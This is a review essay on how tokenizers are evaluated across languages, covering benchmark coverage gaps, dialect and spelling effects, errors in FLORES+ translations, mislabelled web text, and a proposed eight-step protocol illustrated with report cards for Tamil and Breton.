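In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks made up of 242 datasets and found that together they cover 219 languages, or 2.9% of documented languages. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract the details from each benchmark's paper, then checked them by hand.

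In an April version of their paper, Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 82 of these languages (37%) appear in only one benchmark and 48 (22%) in only one dataset. The numbers differ because one benchmark can contain several datasets. For the 48 languages, nobody can check a model's result against a second dataset. The October 2026 version gives inconsistent figures. Its abstract says that 36% of the languages appear in a single benchmark, while its body says that 48 of the 219 appear in a single dataset but wrongly gives this share as 37%.

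The April version also breaks the data down by region. Each row in the audit is one dataset in one language.

| Region | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 695 | 29% |
| South Asia | 636 | 26% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 543 | 22% |
| Southeast Asia | 211 | 9% |
| East Asia | 133 | 5% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 121 | 5% |
| Central Asia | 60 | 2% |
| Americas | 23 | 1% |
| Oceania | 4 | 0.2% |

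Coverage of Oceania and the Americas is near zero. Uppadhyay and colleagues say the same of Central Asia, but it has almost half as many rows as East Asia. The 23 rows for the Americas presumably cover indigenous languages, since Spanish and Portuguese would have added far more.

Languages that are included in benchmarks can also be tested very little. The ten best-resourced languages have a median of 14 types of task each, while the 160 low-resource languages (the three lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues) typically have only one to three. Translation and classification, including sentiment classification, make up 54% of the rows in the lowest class, compared with 16% in the highest. Safety tests make up about 1% of the rows in the two lowest classes, or roughly eight rows in total.

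Missing tests limit what researchers can learn about tokenizers as well as about models. In the study of 29 metrics, correlations between tokenizer metrics and scores changed sign from task to task. If a language has only a translation test, researchers can't check whether a metric that predicts its translation scores also predicts its reasoning or reading scores.

Developers make little use of existing tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% of them reported no multilingual results. The releases almost never used benchmarks that speakers had written in their own language, such as AfroBench for African languages and MILU for Indian ones.

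### Dialects

FLORES+ has one English text and, for most other languages, one text in the standard variety. A metric computed on it therefore gives little information about the dialects.

In *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025) examined whether scores fall as the token premium, which they call tokenization parity, rises. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT (mBERT), Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2 on three tasks: identifying a text's dialect, classifying sentences by topic, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. If a high premium harms a model, the correlation between premium and score should be negative.

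| Task | mBERT | Phi-3.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the dialect | +0.48 | +0.64 | −0.38 |
| Sorting by topic | −0.61 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Finding the answer | −0.94 | −0.83 | −0.53 |

The correlations are negative for the topic and question tasks, but positive for identifying the dialect in the two models that did best at it. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that dialects differ mostly in spelling and word endings, and that a tokenizer that splits text finely keeps these differences visible as separate tokens. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because the dialect task has only five datasets, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

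The study also provides less evidence about dialects than its title suggests. The premiums come from 54 FLORES-200 varieties, which include Standard Arabic but not the Arabic dialects or Swiss German used in the tasks. The topic task compares 29 separate languages, such as Dutch and Gujarati. The question task includes eleven regional varieties of English and seven of Arabic, but each group presumably shared one premium. The correlation therefore mainly reflects differences between languages. For mBERT, it also depends heavily on Korean, where the model scored about 0.1 in both varieties, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 in all other varieties. Those two Korean scores account for almost nine-tenths of the variation.

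Token counts for closely related languages are better evidence of how many tokens an untested dialect might need. In the Indian audit, Bhojpuri and other close relatives of Hindi needed only slightly more tokens than Hindi. These languages have their own FLORES-200 texts, though, and dialects without such texts could need more or fewer tokens than they do.

### Spelling and script

Many minority languages have no single spelling that everyone uses. One example is Piedmontese, a Romance language of north-western Italy with fewer than a million speakers. It is not in FLORES+, although its neighbours Ligurian and Lombard are. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, Vico and Libovický (2026) asked volunteers to translate Italian sentences from FLORES+ into Piedmontese, spelling however felt natural, and collected 145 translations. Of the participants, 11% thought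 people follow the standard spelling when they write Piedmontese, and 42% thought they do not.

| Tokenizer | Piedmontese tokens against English | Italian tokens against English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.74 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 1.47 |
| EuroLLM | 1.65 | 1.26 |
| BPE trained on the three languages and French | 1.53 | 1.17 |

These figures show how many tokens Piedmontese needs as people write it, but not how much of that number is due to spelling. Measuring the effect of spelling would require the same sentences in standard spelling, which Vico and Libovický did not collect. Variation in spelling should in principle raise the token count, because BPE merges frequent strings and each alternative spelling makes the others less frequent. The last row is consistent with this. That tokenizer's Piedmontese training text came from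 Wikipedia, where spelling is more standardised, and Piedmontese still needed 1.32 times as many tokens as Italian.

Unsettled spelling has a clearer effect on translation scores. For "the biggest acquisition" in Piedmontese, a volunteer wrote *la pi granda aquisission*, Gemma wrote *la pì gròssa acquisission* and GPT-4o mini wrote *la piò gròssa aquisission*. Every such difference from the reference lowers the chrF++ score, even where the translation is right. Models scored only 31 to 36 from Italian into Piedmontese, and copying the Italian input unchanged would have beaten all of them. Overlap metrics therefore give scores that are too low for a language without a settled spelling, and they can reward the wrong output.

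A language can also be written in two scripts but tested in only one, and a good result in one script is almost no evidence of a good result in the other. Among the Manding languages, text in N'Ko script needed several times as many tokens as Bambara in Latin letters.

### Mixed, informal and spoken language

Khanna and Li point out that "correct" Hindi usually means formal written Hindi, which leaves out Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that millions of people use every day. They do not measure how mixing languages affects tokenization. The Bengali texts about Python give some indication, since their token premium was higher when they contained fewer English terms. Tests on unmixed text therefore probably overstate the token premium for speakers who mix languages.

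Hinglish writers often spell the Hindi words in Latin letters too. In the Indian audit, Latin spelling usually made little difference to the token count with GPT-4o's tokenizer but produced many more tokens with Sarvam-1's. A test on Devanagari text would therefore make Sarvam-1's tokenizer look much better for these writers than it is.

Nearly all the test text is edited prose. FLORES+ sentences come from Wikinews, a children's encyclopedia and a travel guide, and TokLens uses Wikipedia. MorphScore takes its words from annotated collections, and Arnett and colleagues note that many of these have a single source, such as news articles. Chat messages contain abbreviations, improvised spellings and words with missing accents, which a tokenizer's vocabulary is less likely to include. The metrics probably underestimate how many tokens such writing needs, although leaving out an accent can reduce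 the number.

About half of the documented languages are unwritten, going by the two totals above. Text metrics don't apply to them, and a model can serve their speakers only through speech.

### Translated sentences and errors in FLORES+

Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the rows in their audit were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that translated benchmarks correlate less with local people's judgments of models (0.47) than benchmarks made for the language do (0.68).

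Translated text seems to do less harm when the aim is to rank tokenizers. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) compares its tokenizer for Indian languages with others on 27 million documents and on FLORES-200, which is translated. The tokenizers ranked in the same order on both, with differences of similar size. However, the 27 million documents came from the same sources as the text used to design that tokenizer, and the test covers only one group of languages.

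Researchers generally treat FLORES+ as reliable. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing translation metrics, is built on it because native speakers had carefully checked the translations. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker of each of four languages recheck the first 50 sentences. They gave a correct sentence 3 points, one with minor errors 2, one with major errors 1 and one with critical errors 0, then divided the total by the highest possible total to get a quality score.

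| | Asante Twi | Japanese | Jinghpaw | South Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sentences | 27 | 34 | 1 | 12 |
| Sentences with critical errors | 0 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Cases of omitted information | 3 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Cases of wrong spelling | 5 | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| Cases of unnatural translation | 8 | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| Quality score | 70% | 76% | 40% | 64% |

The FLORES quality threshold was 90%, but the formula behind it is unpublished, so the scores are not strictly comparable with it. On a second formula, which divides the errors by the number of words, Asante Twi passes with 94% and the other three languages still fail. Only one speaker judged each language, and some of the errors they marked may be matters of taste, but that can hardly explain a result of only one correct sentence out of 50. Earlier work cited by Taguchi and colleagues also found systematic errors in the FLORES texts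 for four African languages.

When a translation omits part of the original, the language appears to need fewer tokens than it does. One English sentence in FLORES-200 says that the police asked protesters to return to the pavement because they had to balance the right to protest with the traffic building up. The Jinghpaw (also called Jingpho) version leaves out the police and the right to protest, and tells people to organise the houses that blocked the way. It has 31 words, while a speaker's corrected version has 49. If omissions are as common in the rest of the text, Jinghpaw's true word count and token premium are higher than those measured on FLORES-200.

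Spelling errors can distort several metrics at once. In South Azerbaijani, the possessive ending in *ruznaməsi* ("his or her newspaper") should follow an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner. FLORES+ often has a space or nothing in its place. A space turns one word into two, which lowers the number of tokens per word. The non-joiner takes three bytes and a space takes one, so both errors also make the sentences too short in bytes.

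Unnatural translations have no such clear effect on token counts. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted word for "pit stop". The speaker also knew of none for "spring" as a season, because the region where people speak Jinghpaw does not have four seasons. A translator may then write a long explanation, borrow the English word or drop the idea, and each choice changes the token count differently. Translators into Latin-script languages often copy the text's many names unchanged, so the names take the same number of tokens as in English and move the token premium towards 1. Copied names also raise a translation program's score, even though the program did not translate them.

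A model's predictions on test sentences will also be too good if it saw those sentences during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that earlier studies, which looked for overlapping text, flagged all seven models they tested on FLORES. Their own method, which compares a model's performance on original and paraphrased sentences, flagged only 1.2% of combinations of model and language. They warn that it works less well in low-resource languages, where the paraphrases are worse, so a low rate there does not prove that the models haven't seen the test sentences. Token counts are not affected, because a tokenizer splits a text the same way whether or not a model has seen it.

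### Web text with the wrong language label

Outside FLORES+, researchers mostly use text from the web, and a program has to identify the language of each page. Its errors matter most for small languages. If the program mislabels one Italian page in a thousand as Ligurian, the mislabeled pages can outnumber the real Ligurian ones, because there are so many more Italian pages.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the collection that supplied the training text for many of the tokenizer experiments, more than 90% of the data for some small languages with a large close relative was pages in the larger language. To find such cases, the team listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, and counted the documents that contained none of them. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test. The team removed most of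 the failing documents in those languages, and manual checks in three of the languages found that the share of correctly labelled text had risen by up to almost 30%.

Wrong labels usually make a small language look better served than it is. Suppose 60% of the words in a corpus labelled Ligurian are really Italian. If a tokenizer needs 1.5 tokens per word for Italian and 2.5 for Ligurian, it will average 1.9 on this corpus. A tokenizer trained on the corpus would also learn mostly Italian strings, and Ligurian would appear to have more training text than it does.

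Even correctly labelled text can come from a narrow range of sources. Of the 1,868 language-script combinations in FineWeb2, 70% take more than half of their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. A tokenizer trained on Bible text will have entries for biblical names and few for everyday words. It will score well on more Bible text, but that score will not show how well it handles a news report or a message to a doctor.

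### A tokenizer chosen on nine languages

To choose one tokenizer for all their experiments, Penedo and colleagues compared existing ones on nine "canary" languages, which stood in for the rest: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language they separated Wikipedia text into words with software made for that language, then measured tokens per word and the share of words split into several tokens. They chose the tokenizer of Google's Gemma, which averaged better than others with a similar vocabulary of about 250,000 entries.

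This choice was reasonable because the team wanted to compare sets of training data, which only requires the tokenizer to stay the same within each comparison. They also trained a separate model for each language and counted words in a way that handles Chinese and Thai better than counting by spaces does. When they tested the finished collection on five other languages, it mostly held up against earlier ones.

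But the nine languages are about 0.5% of the language-script combinations in the collection, and the five added for checking are German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese. None of the fourteen uses the Ethiopic, Tibetan, Khmer, Myanmar or N'Ko script. An average over nine languages that have usable vocabulary entries can't reveal that the tokenizer has almost no entries for another script. N'Ko is an example of this risk, since even the tokenizer of Gemma 4, a later model in the same family, encodes it very inefficiently.

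The team chose its filters by training models that all used Gemma's vocabulary, then applied the resulting rules to more than 1,000 languages. If a filter helps only when the tokenizer fits the language, these tests would not have shown that.

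## What should a standard evaluation of a tokenizer contain?

A standard evaluation should check a tokenizer for faults, count the tokens each language needs on parallel text, and compare small models that differ only in their tokenizers. It should also report every result separately for each language. Alqahtani and colleagues say the field lacks standard metrics and diagnostic tools, and Gubler's *Tokka-Bench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about comparisons across many languages. Two 2026 papers contain most of what a standard would need, though neither sets out a complete procedure.

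### Two proposals in print

Alqahtani and colleagues argue that developers should choose a tokenizer for each model instead of inheriting one. They say a good tokenizer reflects the structure of its languages, suits what its users write about, runs within the available time and memory, and fits the model's architecture. They propose testing tokenizers on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
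|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the vocabulary suit the words of the language or field? | The medical term *pheochromocytoma* should not break into many pieces |
| Generalisability | Does the tokenizer handle forms it has not met? | *Re-nationalized* should split into its parts |
| Linguistic alignment | Do cuts follow meaningful parts? | Arabic *yaktubūn* ("they write") and *yarsimūn* ("they draw") should split alike |
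| Robustness | Does it cope with typing errors, dialects and mixed languages? | An English sentence containing the Spanish *en la reunión* |
| Representation utilisation | How much of the vocabulary does the test use? | A benchmark that uses 30% of the tokens leaves 70% untested |

These dimensions can conflict. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the Arabic word for "and they will recognize it" into 11 tokens and Llama 3.1's splits it into 3, while a tokenizer that follows the word's meaningful parts needs 5. Llama 3.1's uses the fewest tokens, but the third best matches the word's structure, and a single overall score would not show this difference.

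Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that the paper is mainly conceptual and leaves benchmarks for the five dimensions to future work. It lists figures that developers should publish, including tokens per 1,000 characters in each language, parity ratios, and the estimated computation for training on a fixed amount of data. Like other per-character figures, tokens per 1,000 characters can be used to compare tokenizers within one language but not to compare languages.

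Meister and colleagues make four narrower recommendations, based on their 54 tokenizers:

- Test candidates on every language the model will serve, or at least on a sample that covers different levels of resources and different scripts.
- Start with tokenizer training text in the same proportions as the model's training text. Test any extra share for a small language before adopting it, since every such change in the study raised bits per byte (BPB).
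- Use intrinsic metrics to discard weak candidates, not as targets in training.
- Fix the scoring method. Divide by the bytes of the original text, format the test text as in training, and add bits per sentence where parallel text exists.

### A protocol in eight steps

The table and the order of its steps are a synthesis of these proposals and the practice of several audits. Steps that take few resources come first, to rule out weak tokenizers before anyone trains a model.

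| Step | Action | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify each language by its ISO 639-3, ISO 15924 and Glottolog codes | Practice of Variš and colleagues |
| 2 | Run integrity checks and repair any fault before continuing | Checks from Meister; repairing first is synthesis |
| 3 | Count tokens per sentence on parallel text, as totals and as a ratio to English | Unit from Meister; common English baseline from Arimbur and colleagues |
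| 4 | Measure the other metrics in each language and discard weak candidates | Recommendation of Meister and colleagues |
| 5 | Train small models that differ only in their tokenizers | Method of Meister and colleagues; making it a standard step is synthesis |
| 6 | Score them in bits per byte of the original text and in bits per sentence | Recommendation of Meister and colleagues |
| 7 | Report the worst-served languages beside the mean | Synthesis |
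| 8 | Publish texts, versions, random seeds and code | Call by Alqahtani and colleagues; practice of Arimbur and colleagues |

### Codes, faults and token counts

A language's name alone does not identify the text a researcher tested. ISO 639-3 provides three-letter codes for languages, ISO 15924 provides four-letter codes for scripts, and Glottolog codes can also distinguish dialects. Arimbur and colleagues found that, with Sarvam-1's tokenizer, Kashmiri needed 1.74 times as many tokens as English in Devanagari and 7.25 times as many in Arabic script, so a result labelled only "Kashmiri" could refer to either script.

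Integrity checks have to come before scoring because a fault can improve a score. Meister and colleagues built two versions of an English-trained tokenizer, one missing 32 byte values (including the opening curly bracket and most control characters) and one complete. The model with the faulty version had a lower (better) BPB in 30 of 31 languages. The average difference was 0.009, more than twice what chance is likely to produce, so comparing scores without the check would have favored the faulty tokenizer.

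The checks also need to cover unusual input, such as control markers and repeated whitespace. The French-optimised tokenizer that Serval built restored more than 45,000 test sentences exactly, but it drops text that spells out one of its control markers. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model trained from scratch, reports that an earlier model's tokenizer turned every run of spaces and line breaks into a single space, so that model never saw line breaks or indentation. The new tokenizer restores text exactly, but 14.3% of its token boundaries in Tamil fall inside a grapheme, compared with 4.7% for the old one. The team did not measure how this affected the model. Until someone does, a standard should record such splits without counting them as a failure.

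A standard evaluation should report total token counts as well as each language's premium, the ratio of its token count to that of English, because a tokenizer that encodes English inefficiently gets a lower premium. Sarvam-1's Tamil premium of 1.16 is 21% below Sarvam-30B's 1.47, but Sarvam-1 uses only 9% fewer tokens for the same Tamil sentences.

A standard evaluation should also cover more than one kind of text, because a tokenizer's results can differ between them. On Tamil prose, the new Agaram tokenizer uses no fewer tokens than the old one. It needs more tokens per word for classical verse (2.29 against 1.80) but far fewer for Tamil in Latin letters. With the old tokenizer, a sentence in Latin letters took 2.71 times as many tokens as the same sentence in Tamil script. With Agaram, it takes 1.67 times as many. The evaluation should include informal and romanised text wherever people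 write that way.

Each count also needs a margin of error. Serval calculated it by resampling whole documents, because sentences from the same article resemble each other. Its intervals were about 1.6 times as wide as those in an earlier draft, which resampled sentences or short blocks.

### Metrics, matched models and scores

Many of the other metrics exist in several versions, and a standard has to choose one of each. Rényi efficiency, for example, depends on the parameter α and the divisor. Meister and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the full vocabulary size, and warn that counting only the entries the text uses gives values on a different scale. The figure of about 0.7 that Variš and colleagues report for Tamil with Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 is comparable only with figures calculated with the same α and divisor.

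Vocabulary utilisation can also mislead when tokenizers have vocabularies of different sizes. Gubler found that an average language uses 16.8% of GPT-2's vocabulary and only 5.3% of Gemma 3's. But Gemma 3's vocabulary is five times as large, so these shares amount to about 8,400 and 13,900 entries respectively. The standard should require the number of entries as well as the share. Gubler also took a single 2-megabyte sample per language and cautions that a change of topic could affect the results. Testing several samples would show how much they vary, which Gubler did not estimate.

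Step 5 takes the most computation. In the 54-tokenizer study, models with 0.22 billion parameters ranked tokenizers much as the full-size models did, using roughly a fifteenth of the computation, estimated as parameters multiplied by training tokens. Models with 0.38 and 0.60 billion parameters matched the full-size ranking no better, but the comparison covered only 17 tokenizers (136 pairs), so the differences in agreement between model sizes amount to a few pairs.

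Models given the same mixture of text can end up training on different text. The program that fed documents to the models cropped those that did not fit, discarding between 30% and 44% of the text, depending on the tokenizer. With the English-only tokenizer, Tamil's share of the text the model trained on was 41% below its share of the mixture. With one Unigram tokenizer, the share of Chinese was 38% above its share of the mixture. Researchers should therefore record how many bytes of each language each model trained on, and how many times it trained on them.

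A standard evaluation also needs several runs with different random starting values. In the 54-tokenizer study, chance alone could make two runs with the same tokenizer differ by about 0.0065 in a single language's BPB. Chance variation is larger in languages with less text, so a threshold for Tamil should come from repeated runs scored on Tamil rather than from this value, which is pooled across 31 languages.

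The choice of byte count in step 6 matters for any language with accents. Suppose that a Breton text of 50 bytes contains five letters *ñ* and a model needs 100 bits to encode it. Each *ñ* takes two bytes in its combined form but three if the tokenizer stores the accent separately, so that tokenizer's decoded output has 55 bytes. The score is 2.0 bits per byte on the original text and 1.82 on the output, a 9% improvement that comes only from the larger byte count.

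Comparisons between languages need bits per sentence, because BPB depends on how many bytes a language's sentences take. For an average FLORES+ sentence, the spread across the 54 tokenizers is 0.062 BPB in Chinese and 0.022 BPB in Bengali, but both equal about 7.7 bits. In *Apples to Apples?*, the bits a model needed for a whole sentence had no significant correlation with the sentence's length in characters, bytes or tokens, while the other five measures all correlated strongly with one of these lengths.

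### The worst language beside the mean

A tokenizer can have a better average score than others and still fail some languages almost completely. The table uses the token premiums that Arimbur and colleagues measured for 25 combinations of Indian language and script.

| Tokenizer | Median premium | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-1 | 1.38 | 11.78 (Santali) |
| Sarvam-30B | 1.53 | 2.50 (Meitei) |
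| GPT-4o | 1.82 | 13.72 (Santali) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.26 | 12.93 (Odia) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.00 | 6.44 (Santali) |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.54 | 9.73 (Odia) |
| GPT-4 | 4.98 | 12.76 (Santali) |

Sarvam-1 has the best median, but Sarvam-30B is a much safer choice for a service that has to work in all these languages. DeepSeek-V3 has a worse median than GPT-4o, but its highest premium is less than half of GPT-4o's.

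Improving a tokenizer for a large language can make it worse for neighbouring languages. Serval's French-optimised tokenizer needs fewer tokens than Mistral's for French, but on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights it needs 3.7% more for Breton, 5.6% more for Occitan and 7.1% more for Corsican. A developer who tested only French and English would report an improvement and miss these increases.

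Even when every language improves, the average doesn't show how much each one gained. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that adding vocabulary entries lowered the average number of tokens per word in eight Indian languages by 38.6%. The reduction was 19.2% in Hindi, 39.1% in Tamil (from 3.77 to 2.29) and 47.1% in Gujarati.

### What to publish

Arimbur and colleagues published their raw token counts, their scripts, the exact revision of each tokenizer and a checksum for the test text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They left out IN22-Conv, a set of parallel conversations in 22 Indian languages, because access requires an account and acceptance of its terms, so they did not measure conversational text in Indian scripts. A standard should use texts that anyone can download.

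Serval wrote down its hypotheses before running the final test, froze the tokenizer, and chose six text collections that had not been used in its design. Checksums show that the files did not change, but they don't prove when the plan was written, so Serval intends to deposit future plans publicly in advance. Researchers should also check for overlap between the test and training text. In Serval's test, 503 of 11,198 longer sentences (4.5%) appeared word for word in the tokenizer's training text, though removing them left the results almost unchanged.

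### Report cards for Tamil and Breton

The card below shows which parts of the protocol can be filled in from existing work for a large language and for a regional language of France. A dash means that these audits and experiments give no figure for that entry.

| Entry | Tamil | Breton |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | tam, Taml, tami1289 | bre, Latn, bret1244 |
| Parallel text | FLORES-200, 2,009 sentences | Universal Declaration, about 1,750 English words |
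| Integrity verdict | – | – |
| Tokens per sentence, GPT-4o | 52 (English: 26) | – |
| Token premium, GPT-4o | 1.98 | – |
| Token premium, several tokenizers | 1.16 (Sarvam-1) to 7.63 (GPT-4) | About 2 (median of six) |
| Compared with the national language | – | 1.45 times French |
| Latin letters compared with usual script | 1.04 times as many tokens (GPT-4o), 1.86 times (Sarvam-1) | Not applicable |
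| Rényi efficiency | About 0.7 (Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3) | – |
| Cuts at word stems | Precision 0.10, recall 1.00 (Llama 2) | – |
| BPB, matched models | +0.267 when the tokenizer favours Tamil most | – |
| Bits per sentence, matched models | Spread among the two widest of 31 languages | – |
| Task scores, matched models | Near chance on XCOPA | – |

The entries on the Tamil card describe different tokenizers, so the card is less complete than it looks. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, it gives token counts but no measure of how well a model learns Tamil. The token-count research did not include tests of answer quality, and the models in the matched experiments were too small to answer questions.

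The card leaves out tokens per word because the published figures can't be compared. *Agaram 2.5B* gives 9.4 tokens per Tamil word for Qwen2.5, and the eight-language study started from 3.77 with another tokenizer, but the two used different text samples.

The figures on the Breton card are rough because they come from one short document. MorphScore and the grammar test MultiBLiMP both cover Breton and could supply further entries. The card does not show whether a different tokenizer would help a model learn Breton, because Breton is not among the 31 languages in the matched experiments.

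### Objections

A standard could lock in metrics that don't predict quality. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* tested 29 metrics and found none that predicted performance across models, tasks and languages. Some researchers also judge tokenizers by spelling tests, such as counting the letters in a word, but the study found that results on these were only weakly related to performance on other tasks.

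This is a good reason not to combine the metrics into one score or set a pass mark for them. It is a weaker objection to the protocol, which uses the metrics only to discard candidates and then relies on trained models. Token counts belong in any standard regardless of what they predict, because users pay per token. But the objection still holds for task performance, because BPB predicts task scores poorly and small models can barely do the tasks. The protocol therefore can't yet show that a tokenizer makes a model more useful to a Tamil speaker.

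Developers may also optimise whatever the standard measures. Duplicate vocabulary entries raise Rényi efficiency while making a model worse, and the token premium is even easier to manipulate. Serval got a French premium of 0.74 by raising the French share of the training text, largely because English then needed many more tokens. The premium can also rise when a tokenizer improves. The last version of Serval's tokenizer used fewer tokens than the first in both languages, but the premium rose from 1.18 to 1.20 because English improved more.

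Publishing total counts exposes both effects. Alqahtani and colleagues recommend backing up intrinsic metrics with quick tests on a model, which would catch the duplicate entries. Choosing the test text after the developers have frozen the tokenizer would make it harder to tune the tokenizer for the test.

The cost of matched training is a more serious obstacle for small teams. Steps 1 to 4 need no training, and Alqahtani and colleagues point out that many such checks work on existing models. A team could then train small models only for the few tokenizers that do best in those steps, or train none if it is adapting a model that already has a tokenizer. In that case the team chooses between keeping the vocabulary and extending it, and extension has limits. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

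Besides money, the supply of text is a constraint. FineWeb2 held about 24% of the Urdu text and less than 5% of the Amharic text that the 29-metric study planned to use for its larger single-language models. Many minority languages have much less text than Amharic. For them, step 5 can show how a shared tokenizer affects a model that learns the language alongside others, but not how well a model trained only on that language could learn it.

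Many languages have no parallel text beyond the Universal Declaration, which exists in some 390 languages according to Serval. For these languages, a new translation of 200 sentences would be enough to tell a premium of 1.5 from one of 2.0. Arimbur and colleagues calculated margins of error of at most ±0.041 for Hindi and Marathi, using 2,009 sentences. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of sentences, so 200 sentences would give about ±0.13, or ±0.21 if the correction for similar sentences is as large as in Serval's data. Volunteers translated 145 FLORES+ sentences into Piedmontese, so a target of 200 is realistic. If the new sentences come from FLORES+, the results will also be comparable with those for 200 other varieties.

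The last objection concerns who chooses the languages. In practice, the choice often depends on what text is available. Arimbur and colleagues tested every Indian language in FLORES-200, which leaves out Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, although India's constitution lists all three. In the workflow of Alqahtani and colleagues, developers first define the target languages, dialects and cultural contexts, and speakers have no explicit part in that decision. Reporting is also voluntary, and about a third of recent model releases gave no multilingual results.

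A protocol can't settle who should decide which languages to test, but it can require a list of the languages that a model's developers say it supports and that the test left out. It can also require that speakers choose the script and spelling of the test text and check a sample of the translations. This check can be small. One Jinghpaw speaker rechecked 50 sentences from FLORES+ and accepted only one as correct.
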